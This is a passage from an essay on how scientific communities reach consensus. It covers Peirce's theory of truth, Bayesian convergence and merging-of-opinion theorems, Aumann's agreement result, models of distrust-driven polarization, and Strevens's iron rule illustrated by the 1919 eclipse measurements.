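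Peirce used "fated" to mean only that the outcome is sure to come about. He said people might accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race survives, but that would not make it true, because it would still not be what enough investigation would lead to. If another species later took up the question, it would have to arrive at the true opinion. According to *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019), Peirce later spoke less of fate and unanimity. By 1908 he was defining truth by the satisfaction people would find if they pushed inquiry as far as it could go, whether or not anybody ever does.

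This account has trouble with facts that have left no trace, such as how many leaves an oak had ten thousand years ago. Peirce's principle, as Klemick states it in *Of Hopes and Hinges*, is roughly that people who inquired into a true claim long enough and well enough would believe it. Klemick borrows an example from Misak, the number of times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. If no inquiry would settle on a number, the principle implies that no number is the true one, not even zero.

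Peirce had anticipated the objection. He replied that nobody can be sure what science will discover in ten thousand years, and that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. Klemick answers that Peirce's principle requires that people would find the answer to every question, and that being unable to rule out finding the answer to any particular question doesn't establish this. The comparison with the stars doesn't help much either, because starlight had been carrying the evidence to Earth all along, whereas a sneeze in 1945 may have left nothing to find.

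In later writings Peirce made a more modest claim, that inquirers must *hope* their question has an answer they can find. He compared them to a player of whist, a card game, who has three cards left and can win the deciding trick only if the other cards are distributed in a certain way. The player should play as if they are, without believing it. Andrew Howat, another interpreter, thinks Peirce's principle works as a "hinge", a claim so basic to inquiry that people can neither support nor seriously doubt it. Klemick disagrees, because researchers often doubt that their question has an answer and carry on anyway. If Klemick is right, scientists can reasonably keep looking without assuming that every truth is discoverable.

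Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, defends a version of Peirce's view without strictly defining truth. She describes a true belief as one that further investigation and argument would never overturn. Following the British philosopher David Wiggins, she also lists several features of truth. One is that people will converge on a true claim under favourable circumstances, and the best explanation of their convergence will depend on the claim's being true. The qualification "under favourable circumstances" seems to allow for a truth about how many times Churchill sneezed in 1945, even though the sneezes could be counted only then.

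Misak applies this test to the shape of the Earth. A great variety of evidence explains why most people believe that the Earth is round, while conspiracy theories and politics explain why a few believe that it is flat. Flat-Earth believers also have trouble explaining why the Pole Star sinks towards the horizon as a traveller goes south. The test is close to asking what the geologists would have concluded about the climate if the warming had been natural.

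Misak has also argued that it adds nothing to ask whether the results of sufficiently rigorous inquiry are "really" true. *Pragmatic Scruples and the Correspondence Theory of Truth* (2010) defends the correspondence theory against this argument. If the Earth's shape explains why investigators agree about it, it is natural to say that the shape also makes their opinion true, and would do so even if nobody had investigated it. Someone who accepts the correspondence theory can therefore use Misak's test without accepting the rest of her view.

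### How distinctive science is

Peirce meant something very broad by the method of science, as did his fellow pragmatist John Dewey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey counted even cooking and repairing small engines as scientific. On this reading, Peirce's argument supports settling beliefs by experience, but has little bearing on laboratories and journals.

Polynesian navigators tested their beliefs against experience. They settled islands across the Pacific without instruments or writing, steering by the rising and setting points of stars, by ocean swells and by birds that return to land at night. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, used such methods to guide the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* about 4,000 kilometres from Hawaii to Tahiti. Tahiti's position is an external permanency in Peirce's sense, so a navigator with a bad method would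 miss the island.

In *Science as a global public*, Boulton calls traditional knowledge scientific in spirit when people base general rules on repeated observations and adapt them as they discover exceptions. He does not consider it science in the strict sense, because its holders do not publish their claims and evidence for others to test and possibly refute. The distinction matters because practical success tests only some beliefs. A sailor can work out latitude from the stars just as well by assuming that the sky turns around a fixed Earth, so centuries of good navigation could not have settled the dispute between Galileo and Bellarmine. Bessel's measurement could bear on that dispute because astronomers had looked for an effect that was of no use in navigation.

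Courts also hear evidence from opposed parties, but they must reach a verdict because a judge cannot keep a defendant waiting until all investigators agree. The verdict decides what will happen even if neither side changes its mind. In Peirce's terms, courts use evidence to reach a decision and authority to make it final. Wessel argues in *Scientific Truth and the Courts* that the law's purpose is to let people live together in harmony, not necessarily to find the truth in the short term.

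For social reasons, courts also exclude some evidence that would persuade a sensible person. *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007) gives the example of a police commissioner who confides that a certain man runs the city's crime. That is a good reason not to insult the man, but it isn't legal evidence. Science has its own restrictions. The essay's example is a first-person report of wearing white socks one August evening. Readers may believe the report, and a court could hear it as testimony, but it isn't a scientific claim because nobody else can check it by experiment. The philosopher Michael Strevens's "iron rule", that only empirical tests count in official scientific argument, is a similar restriction.

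When a case depends on a scientific question, a court has no independent way to answer it. The American judge Learned Hand complained over a century ago that juries have to choose between rival experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, as *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush* recounts. Courts can defer to scientists. American courts did so in lawsuits over whether Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects, relying partly on a scientific consensus that it was safe. In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, Miller argues that this consensus did not rest on knowledge, so the courts had no good grounds for deferring to it.

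Mathematics is a harder case for Peirce, because mathematicians reach almost universal agreement without experiments. Euclid proved that no finite list of prime numbers is complete. If you multiply all the primes on the list together and add one, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of one, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. With 2, 3 and 5, the result is 31, which is itself prime. Anyone can check each step, and computers can now check much longer proofs, including some that AI systems wrote.

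Peirce thought that mathematics is also constrained by experience. According to Misak, he pointed out that people who manipulate a diagram can be surprised by what happens. A mathematician who wants a complete list of primes cannot produce one, so the outcome is not up to the person thinking, even though the work is all thought. But a proof shows only what follows from its axioms. Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms, and physicists have to take measurements to find out whether space obeys those axioms. Likewise, no proof from axioms alone could establish what has warmed the planet.

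The British physicist John Ziman defined science by its goal, a consensus of rational opinion over the widest possible field. On this definition, a published claim becomes scientific knowledge only when competent and impartial critics have tested it and nearly everyone finds it convincing. Kabadayı's *John M. Ziman'da "Kamusal Bilgi" ya da "Bilim"* reviews the alternatives Ziman considered in his book *Public Knowledge* (1968). Defining science by its useful products confuses it with technology, and Ziman remarked that penicillin is no more science than a cathedral is religion. Defining it as logical inference from observation fits actual research badly, since even good theories often rest on few observations. He rejected defining it as experiment partly because that would exclude pure mathematics.

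Ziman called a question "consensible" if scientists agree that a consensus on it is possible and desirable (Nerlich 2013, *Science as public and consensible knowledge*). Ziman also insisted that the group competent to criticise a claim must be larger and more open than the group that fully accepts the current view. A community that reached unanimity by expelling everyone who objected would fail this condition, as would Peirce's authoritarian state, however long its doctrines lasted.

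Open criticism can still take a long time to work. Early in the twentieth century Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had drifted apart, citing the matching coastlines of Africa and South America and similar plants and animals on the southern continents. Leading geologists rejected the idea for about fifty years, partly because a well-known Cambridge mathematician had calculated that the Earth's crust was too rigid. Ziman thought a serious effort could have found good evidence much earlier. New studies of magnetism in rocks eventually persuaded a younger generation. The magnetism didn't depend on what geologists believed, but those who were nearly certain that continents could not move needed a great deal of evidence to change their minds, and some never did.

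## When shared evidence brings opposed believers together

Probability theory lets us calculate how much evidence a doubter needs. It represents a belief as a number between 0 and 1 and gives a rule for changing that number after a new observation. Two people can start from very different numbers and still follow the same rule, as MacFarlane described Galileo and Bellarmine doing.

Bayes' rule is simplest to use with odds. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.10 means odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is:

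new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of*, the French mathematician Laplace arrived at this rule independently. The probability a person gets by using it to update a prior is called the *posterior*. Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

### Ten positive results

Suppose two communities disagree about whether a pesticide harms bees. The doubters give the claim a prior of 0.10 and the believers give it 0.90. A laboratory has a test that comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the pesticide is harmful and 0.4 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so each one doubles both communities' odds. Ten independent positive results multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024:

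- Doubters: 1/9 × 1,024 ≈ 113.8, a probability of about 0.991.
- Believers: 9 × 1,024 = 9,216, a probability of about 0.9999.

The gap between the communities' probabilities has shrunk from 0.80 to less than 0.01. The believers' odds are still 81 times the doubters' odds, as they were at the start, but odds of 114 to 1 and 9,216 to 1 are both close to certainty.

If the pesticide were harmless, the test would typically give about four positives and six negatives. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, so those ten results would multiply the odds of harm by 2⁴ × (1/3)⁶ ≈ 0.022. The believers' probability of harm would fall from 0.90 to about 0.16, and the doubters' to about 0.002. Which view the communities eventually agree on therefore depends on whether the pesticide is harmful.

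People who follow the rule cannot expect in advance that their belief will move in a particular direction. A doubter expects a positive result with probability 0.44, which would raise the belief to 0.18, and a negative one with probability 0.56, which would lower it to 0.036. The average of these two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.10, the doubter's starting belief. Researchers have turned this balance, known as the martingale property, into a test for AI systems.

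### A laboratory that might be rigged

The calculation assumed that the laboratory reports what it finds. An *auxiliary assumption* is anything a prediction depends on besides the hypothesis, such as an instrument working properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of blood tests, which count for or against a diagnosis only in light of assumptions about how each disease affects the results. People who disagree about an auxiliary assumption can assign different likelihood ratios to the same report.

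Let the doubters think there is an even chance that the laboratory reports "positive" whatever happens, perhaps because a rival manufacturer pays for it. They have to average over the two possibilities:

- Probability of ten positives if the claim is true: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.5537.
- Probability of ten positives if the claim is false: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.5001.

The likelihood ratio is now only about 1.107, so the doubters' odds rise from 0.111 to 0.123, and their probability from 0.10 to about 0.11. If the believers trust the laboratory completely, the same ten reports widen the gap between the communities from 0.80 to 0.89. The doubters have mostly changed their minds about the laboratory, raising the probability that it is rigged from 0.50 to 0.99.

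More positive reports do not persuade the doubters. Their belief that the pesticide is harmful peaks at about 0.14 after three positives, then falls to 0.101 after twenty. Even if the pesticide is harmful, an honest laboratory should get a negative result about one time in five, so a long unbroken run of positives increasingly suggests that the laboratory is rigged. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptographic tests, where even a low rate of systematic failure made high confidence very hard to reach. In the pesticide example, a 1% suspicion of rigging would hold the doubters' belief at 0.56 after ten positives, compared with 0.991 if they had no suspicion.

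Now suppose one of the ten reports is negative. A laboratory that always reports "positive" could not have produced it, so the doubters can rule out that possibility. Nine positives and one negative multiply the odds by 2⁹ × 1/3 ≈ 170.7. The doubters' odds become 1/9 × 170.7 ≈ 19, or a probability of about 0.95.

| Reports | Suspicion that the laboratory always reports "positive" | Doubters | Believers |
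|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reports | – | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ten positive | None | 0.991 | 0.9999 |
| Ten positive | 1% | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Ten positive | 50% | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Nine positive, one negative | 50% | 0.95 | 0.999 |

If the negative report comes last, it raises the doubters' belief from 0.11 to 0.95, even though a negative result by itself counts against the claim. One negative report among the ten lowers belief only slightly among readers who trusted the laboratory all along. A doubter who trusted it would end at 0.95 instead of 0.991. A laboratory that wants to persuade sceptics therefore has a good reason to publish its negative results.

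But a dishonest laboratory could publish a few negatives to look honest. If the doubters think a rigged laboratory would report a negative one time in ten whatever it found, nine positives and one negative raise their confidence only to 0.16. Negative results persuade people when a dishonest laboratory would have been unlikely to publish them. Listing experiments publicly before any of them begins helps because anyone can then notice a missing result. The doubters could also run the test themselves. Four positives from a laboratory they fully trust would raise their confidence from 0.10 to 0.64, higher than any unbroken run of positives from the laboratory they suspect.

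### The merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, of the University of California, Berkeley, proved a much more general result about convergence. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) sums it up as the claim that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree if they have enough data in common.

Let P and Q be the probabilities that two people give to everything that might happen in an endless series of observations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The theorem has two main conditions:

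1. They agree on what is possible. For every event D, P(D) > 0 exactly when Q(D) > 0.
2. They see the same observations, and both update on them by the rules of probability.

After n observations, each person has a probability for every event A that concerns the future observations. Let dₙ be the largest disagreement they have about any such event:

dₙ = sup over A of | P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ) |

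("Sup" means the maximum, or the value that the disagreements approach if there is no maximum.) Then dₙ → 0 as n → ∞, with probability 1 under both P and Q. So both people are certain that their forecasts will eventually become and stay as close as anyone likes, for all future events at once.

The proof follows the ratio between the probabilities the two people gave to the observations so far. Under the first condition, this ratio almost surely converges to a finite number above zero. If their forecasts kept differing substantially, new observations would keep moving the ratio, and it could not converge.

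QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with simulations, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist gives it 0.89, but neither rules out any range of biases. After 600 simulated tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about 0.64 and 0.65. The largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event involving future tosses falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies when the coin's bias is drawn at random from one of the two people's priors. It doesn't cover this simulation, because both people gave zero probability to the bias being exactly 0.65, but a different theorem does.

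Beliefs converge much more slowly here than in the pesticide example, where ten results were enough. That example had only two possibilities, and each result doubled the odds. With the coin, the two people have to distinguish biases as close as 0.64 and 0.65. The average disagreement is still 0.18 after 1,000 tosses and 0.06 after 10,000.

Shared evidence can fail to bring people together when the condition about what is possible is not met. If one person is certain that the coin's bias is 0.30 and another that it is 0.75, no number of tosses changes either forecast. This can happen even if only one side is closed-minded. In an example from QuantEcon, one person rules out every bias above one half and the other rules out nothing. If the coin favours heads, the largest disagreement between them grows towards 1. In the pesticide example, a community with a prior of zero has odds of zero, which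 remain zero when multiplied by 1,024. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) includes a proof that the condition is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient.

Critics of the Bayesian approach object that priors are subjective, and Bayesians often reply with theorems like this one. As Stewart and Nielsen (2018) describe it in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, the reply is that initial subjectivity matters only for a while. This reply works for people whose priors are similar enough to meet the first condition, but the theorem provides no reason to meet it.

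Merging does not guarantee truth either. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only what the two people believe. Both are certain that they will agree, but if both have ruled out the truth, they may agree on something false or never agree at all.

### Agreeing about the reports but not about the claim

The theorem also concerns predictions of future observations, but people usually want to know what produced them. Suppose both communities suspect the laboratory of rigging its reports. After ten positive reports, the doubters expect the eleventh to be positive with probability 0.998 and the believers with probability 0.98. Their predictions have nearly merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. Yet the doubters still give the claim about the pesticide a probability of 0.11 and the believers 0.91, and if the reports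 stay positive, those probabilities will drift back to 0.10 and 0.90.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that far smaller doubts can have a similar effect. In their simplest model, the world is in one of two states, A or B, and two people watch the same endless sequence of signals, each marked *a* or *b*. If both know that a signal matches the state with some fixed probability above one half, they learn the state and agree. The economists then made each person very slightly unsure how accurate the signals are.

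Suppose Nora gives state A a prior of 1/3 and is almost certain that the signals are right 70% of the time, while Omar gives it 2/3 and is almost certain that they are right 75% of the time. Each also gives a tiny probability to some other accuracy, in which case the signals might carry no information about the state. If 75% of the signals turn out to be *a*, Omar becomes almost certain of A, because that is the frequency he expected in state A. Nora expected 70% if the state is A and 30% if it isn't. As the number of signals grows, she can no longer attribute the difference to chance, so she concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to her prior of 1/3.

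Whatever the long-run frequency, at least one of the two people fails to learn the truth, and their beliefs end up at least 1/3 apart. Both could have predicted this, because each is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other won't.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for every model in which people are sure how to read the signals, some vanishingly small doubt produces lasting disagreement of this kind, though not every small doubt does. In one standard family of cases, the result depends on how quickly the probability people give to a signal accuracy falls as that accuracy gets further from the one they expect. Disagreement persists if the probability falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls as fast as in a bell curve. Few people could say which pattern describes their own doubts, so in practice the theorem shows only that agreement may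 fail.

The economists also found that opinions can converge for a long time before they diverge. The first observations give coarse information that everyone reads in much the same way, but how people read the later ones depends on finer assumptions. Their example is a team of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments or the local geology.

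More readings from the same instruments would not remove that suspicion. The inspectors would have to check the instruments another way, such as by testing soil they already know is clean. Nora and Omar have the same problem, because they cannot work out from the sequence of signals how accurate the signals are. Many real disputes are easier, since people can often test an instrument on cases where they already know the answer.

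### Learning from another person's opinion

People rarely see all of each other's evidence, but they do hear each other's conclusions. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are *common knowledge*, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

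Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same prior, in which every bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. The one who gets heads now puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two people agree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. There are four equally likely cases, and a claim is true in cases 1 and 4. Priya can tell only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Sam can tell only whether it is case 4. The actual case is 1, so Priya gives the claim a probability of 1/2, while Sam, who has ruled out case 4, gives it 1/3. They disagree even though each can work out the other's number.

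They lack common knowledge. As far as Sam can tell, the case might be 3, and then Priya would not know his number. Suppose Sam now announces his number. In case 3, this would have ruled out case 4 for Priya, and her number would have dropped to 0. When she says her number is still 1/2, Sam can rule out case 3, and he changes his number to 1/2 as well.

The proof is short. If both numbers are common knowledge, Priya and Sam commonly know that they are in some set of cases, and Priya would have the same number in every case in that set. That number must be the average probability of the claim across the set. The same reasoning applies to Sam, and because they share a prior, the average is the same for both, so their numbers must be equal.

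The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson conclude from results like this that people who keep disagreeing after hearing each other out are probably not being honest. In a passage quoted by Econlib, they write that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. But Većkalov and colleagues found that people who learned how many climate scientists agree barely changed their own beliefs about the climate, and this has more charitable explanations than dishonesty.

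One reason people keep disagreeing is that they don't share priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they should, because only a difference in information could justify a difference in probabilities. The communities in the pesticide example start with different priors, and so do the members of any community who learned different things from their teachers and cannot trace the evidence behind those lessons. Another reason is that people doubt each other's reasoning. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's judgment still disagree heartily, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

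Common knowledge is also much harder to achieve between communities than between two friends. Each person has to believe that the other reports honestly and reasons correctly, that the other believes the same about them, and so on at every level. A Republican who hears a climatologist's opinion on television cannot reply, so the climatologist never learns how the Republican took it. The exchange stops after one message, whereas Priya and Sam needed two. In a longer version of the coin example, neither person knows how many tosses the other has made, and they may have to exchange numbers repeatedly before they agree.

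### Distrust that grows with disagreement

In the pesticide example, the doubters distrusted the laboratory for reasons unrelated to its opinions. Real people, however, often trust a source less because they disagree with it. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) adapts a network model from the philosopher Kevin Zollman to simulate communities of scientists who do this.

Each simulated scientist chooses between two actions, which might be two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it might be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random estimate of the probability that B is better. Those whose estimate is above one half use B on a number of patients and share the results with everyone. The others use A, and nobody learns anything new from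 this. All of them report honestly and want the same outcome.

When Jill hears a result E from Ian, she is not sure that it really occurred. She therefore updates by *Jeffrey's rule*, which averages over the two possibilities. If H is the claim that B is better:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

Her confidence in his report depends on d, the distance between their probabilities for H, and on m, which sets how quickly distrust grows with distance:

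new P(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − old P(E))

If they agree completely, d is 0 and Jill takes the report as certain. Once d × m reaches 1, the report doesn't change her probability for E. With m = 2, scientists ignore anyone whose belief differs from theirs by more than 0.5. The pesticide communities, at 0.10 and 0.90, would ignore each other from the start.

Without distrust (m = 0), every simulated community reached a consensus, usually on the better treatment. With distrust, many split into two stable factions. Members of one were more than 99% sure that B was better, while members of the other preferred A, ran no tests of B, and ignored everyone who did. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in such a split, 40% in a true consensus, and 10% in a false one. They caution that these shares depend on the settings. More scientists ended up with the false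 belief as distrust increased.

The factions can grow from a modest initial difference. In one example, two scientists start with confidence in B of 0.6 and 0.3. The first tests B, gets good results and rises to 0.88. The second discounts those results and rises only to 0.45. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second will discount the next results even more.

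Permanent factions form only when scientists completely distrust anyone whose beliefs are far enough from their own. With m = 1, scientists always gave one another's evidence at least a little weight, and every community reached a consensus, though on average it took two or three times as long as it did without distrust. In another version, scientists treated a report from someone whose beliefs were far enough from theirs as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Splits were then slightly more common than when scientists ignored such reports, and more scientists ended up with the false belief.

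O'Connor and Weatherall compare these factions to the two sides of the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some patients and doctors believe that the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics and needs long treatment. Most physicians disagree, and cite trials in which long treatment brought no benefit. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same papers, but one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects it of serving industry. The model shows that distrust alone could split honest researchers in this way. It doesn't show that distrust caused the Lyme dispute, since the two sides may also have weighed the trials differently for other reasons.

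Distrust could only do harm in this model, because every simulated scientist was reliable. But people were better off discounting the reports of the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, because it selectively shared misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall therefore suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most other sources' results, rather than sources whose opinions differ from one's own. This seems better, although it would fail if most sources shared a bias, and it would lead people to distrust a lone researcher who was right.

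### What an institution could supply

Institutions can create some of the conditions for convergence. A journal or funding agency can give both sides the same evidence by requiring researchers to publish their data and all their results, including unfavorable ones. It can also ask the parties to write down, before an experiment, how probable each outcome would be if they were right and if they were wrong. Had Nora and Omar done this, they would have discovered that they disagreed about the signals before seeing any. Tests on samples with known answers could settle that part of the dispute separately.

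Trust is harder to provide, but an institution can reduce how much of it people need. Doubters who help to run an experiment don't have to rely on a stranger's word that nobody rigged it. O'Connor and Weatherall propose that a neutral group of researchers review the evidence on Lyme disease, in the hope that each side would listen to people whose views are closer to its own. In their model with m = 2, both pesticide communities would give some weight to evidence from a reviewer who was 50% sure. But the doubters would ignore a reviewer who became 99% sure, so the group would do better to report evidence as it finds it than to wait and announce a verdict.

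Public hearings and published replies bring people somewhat closer to common knowledge, because everyone can see who has heard what. But they can't give people the same priors, and no institution can make someone take seriously a claim they have ruled out entirely.

Institutions also can't wait for unlimited observations, so they need tests whose results would be much more probable on one view than on the other. A community that gives a claim one chance in a million needs 27 positive results to raise that probability above 0.99 if each result has a likelihood ratio of 2, but only four if each has a ratio of 100.

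## How experiments settle disputes

Such tests are hard to design, because no hypothesis predicts anything by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Let H be a hypothesis, A all the auxiliary assumptions behind a test of it, and O the observation they jointly predict. If O doesn't happen, logic permits only this conclusion:

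(H and A) → O; not O; therefore not H or not A

When an experiment contradicts a prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. One of Pierre Duhem's examples was Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Foucault used a rotating mirror to show that light travels more slowly in water, and most physicists took this as proof that light is not made of particles. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted only the combination of particles with Newton's other assumptions about how they behave. In 1905 Einstein revived the idea of light particles without those assumptions.

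### Blaming the theory or the equipment

Sometimes scientists can check the suspect assumption. In 2011 neutrinos from the CERN laboratory near Geneva seemed to travel faster than light, which Einstein's theory of relativity forbids. Most physicists blamed the equipment, and an overhaul revealed a loose cable, as Strevens recounts in *The Essential Subjectivity of Science*, a chapter of *The Knowledge Machine* (2020). Much laboratory work consists of such checks. *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment* (2023) lists testing instruments, ruling out outside influences and telling real effects from artefacts.

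At other times nobody can check the assumption until much later. In 1863 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Earth had been cooling since it was molten. His final estimate was 20 to 40 million years, but Darwin's theory of evolution needed hundreds of millions. Kelvin had assumed that heat reaches the surface only by conduction through solid rock, and nobody could look inside the Earth to check. Physicists trusted this assumption more than a speculative theory about species, while biologists trusted the theory more. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Kelvin's estimate was too low because hot rock slowly circulates beneath the crust and radioactive elements add more heat.

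### Strevens's iron rule

Strevens thinks disputes like Kelvin's are normal in science. Scientists estimate how likely various assumptions are, and he calls these estimates *plausibility rankings*. They work much like priors. Like the communities that disagreed about the pesticide laboratory, two scientists can follow the same rule and still weigh a result differently because one of them distrusts the apparatus.

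He argues that no objective rule could fix the rankings, because testing one assumption requires others. In the 1860s Louis Pasteur wanted to show that mould never arises spontaneously in boiled broth exposed to germ-free air. But he could only tell whether air was germ-free by seeing whether mould grew in the broth, which assumed the claim in dispute.

If scientists rank assumptions differently, something else must explain why they so often end up agreeing. Strevens's explanation is a rule about how they argue, which *The Iron Rule of Explanation* divides into two parts. First, scientists must try to settle their arguments by empirical testing. Second, a test between two hypotheses must have a possible outcome that one hypothesis, together with its auxiliary assumptions, can explain and the other cannot. The rule applies only to official argument, such as journal articles. A physicist may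 privately love a theory for its beauty or its fit with religion, but may not offer either as a reason in print.

Strevens illustrates this with two imaginary scientists around 1830. One thinks heat is a fluid, and the other thinks it is the motion of small particles and crosses empty space as rays. They agree to put a pane of glass in a vacuum and time how fast heat passes through it. Rays should pass almost without delay, while a fluid should slow down. If the heat isn't delayed, the scientist who thinks it is a fluid can say it slips through tiny holes in the glass. They can still agree on a further test, such as stacking up many panes. They can use the rule to decide how to continue, but not to decide who is winning.

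Rivalry therefore motivates scientists to collect data. The biochemist Andrew Schally processed brain tissue from 160,000 pigs to isolate a tiny amount of one hormone, partly because he wanted to beat his competitors. Strevens thinks few people would do such work if they could win an argument with less effort.

In the last step of his account, the rankings converge as evidence accumulates. *Baconian Convergence*, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, describes how one theory eventually explains so much more than its rivals that personal differences stop mattering. Even endless readings from one doubted instrument might not achieve this, as with Nora and Omar. But under the iron rule the argument keeps moving to new instruments, and anyone who rejects the results needs a new excuse for each one. If five unrelated excuses each have a one in ten chance of being right, the chance that all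 five are right is one in 100,000.

### The eclipse plates

Strevens's main example of this process is a test of Einstein's general theory of relativity. On 29 May 1919 two British teams photographed a total solar eclipse, one from Sobral in Brazil and the other from Príncipe, an island off West Africa. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun's gravity would shift the apparent position of a star at the Sun's edge by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A calculation the astronomers credited to Newton predicted half as much, 0.87 arcseconds. If gravity had no effect on light, there would be no shift.

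The teams used three telescopes. The figures below come from *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) and *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (Crispino and Kennefick, 2019).

| Telescope | Shift reported at the time (arcseconds) | Remeasured in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
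| Príncipe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 or 1.52, depending on the method | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The astronomers gave no weight to the photographs from the Sobral astrographic telescope and announced that Einstein was right. Strevens, in *Human Frailty*, attributes this to Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe team, loved Einstein's theory and hoped that a British test of German physics would help reconcile the two countries. Strevens says Eddington could explain why the rejected photographs were blurred, but not why blurring should produce the value Newton's theory predicted. The American astronomer W. W. Campbell wrote in 1923 that the logic did not seem entirely clear.

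As with the pesticide laboratory, the strength of the evidence depends on how much people trust its source. In an invented example, a sound telescope would have a 90% chance of giving a reading near 0.9 if Newton is right and a 1% chance if Einstein is right, while a faulty one would have a 20% chance in either case. The reading would then favour Newton by about 16 to 1 for someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault, but by only about 2 to 1 for someone who puts that chance at 80%.

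According to Strevens, later measurements outweighed the bad plates. Astronomers photographed more eclipses and physicists found other tests of relativity, and most of the results fitted Einstein's theory better. People could then say that the telescope must have been faulty, but only because they had already accepted the theory, so this judgment cannot explain why they accepted it.

The archives do not support Strevens's portrait of Eddington. Daniel Kennefick's *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) shows that Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, almost certainly made the decision at Greenwich, while Eddington was in Cambridge and learned of the Sobral results by letter. Dyson was sceptical of relativity and later wrote that the result was contrary to his expectations. When Dyson drafted a report that averaged the two Sobral telescopes and got 1.83, close to Einstein's value, Eddington objected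 that it was arbitrary to combine a result that agreed with the theory and one that didn't to get better agreement.

Dyson also had evidence against the telescope that did not depend on relativity. Charles Davidson, who had operated it, noticed the bad focus while developing the plates, before anyone had measured a shift. A change in magnification can look much like the bending of light, so the Greenwich team had to separate the two effects. They got 0.93 when they estimated the change in magnification from the blurred plates, and 1.52 when they assumed the magnification had not changed. The plates therefore supported Newton only if the telescope's magnification had changed during the eclipse as well as its focus.

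Much of the modern suspicion comes from a 1980 paper by the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour, who argued that the rejected plates were about as good as those from Príncipe. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found that Earman and Glymour had confused the scatter among the measurements with the result's total uncertainty, which also includes errors common to all the plates. Every standard way of combining the three sets gives a value slightly above Einstein's.

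The 1979 remeasurement corrected the bad plates, since Newton's value lies two margins of error below the new figure and Einstein's lies within one. But it came sixty years late, so Strevens is right that it played no part in persuading anyone. Further measurements did persuade people. Campbell photographed the next suitable eclipse, in Australia in 1922, and his results agreed with Einstein. Dyson accepted only then that no hidden error had spoiled the 1919 results. A doubter who makes the next measurement is doing exactly what the iron rule requires. However, Strevens seems to exaggerate how far the original judgment was a matter of taste, because Dyson could support his distrust of the telescope with ordinary optics.

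### Whether the rule is enough

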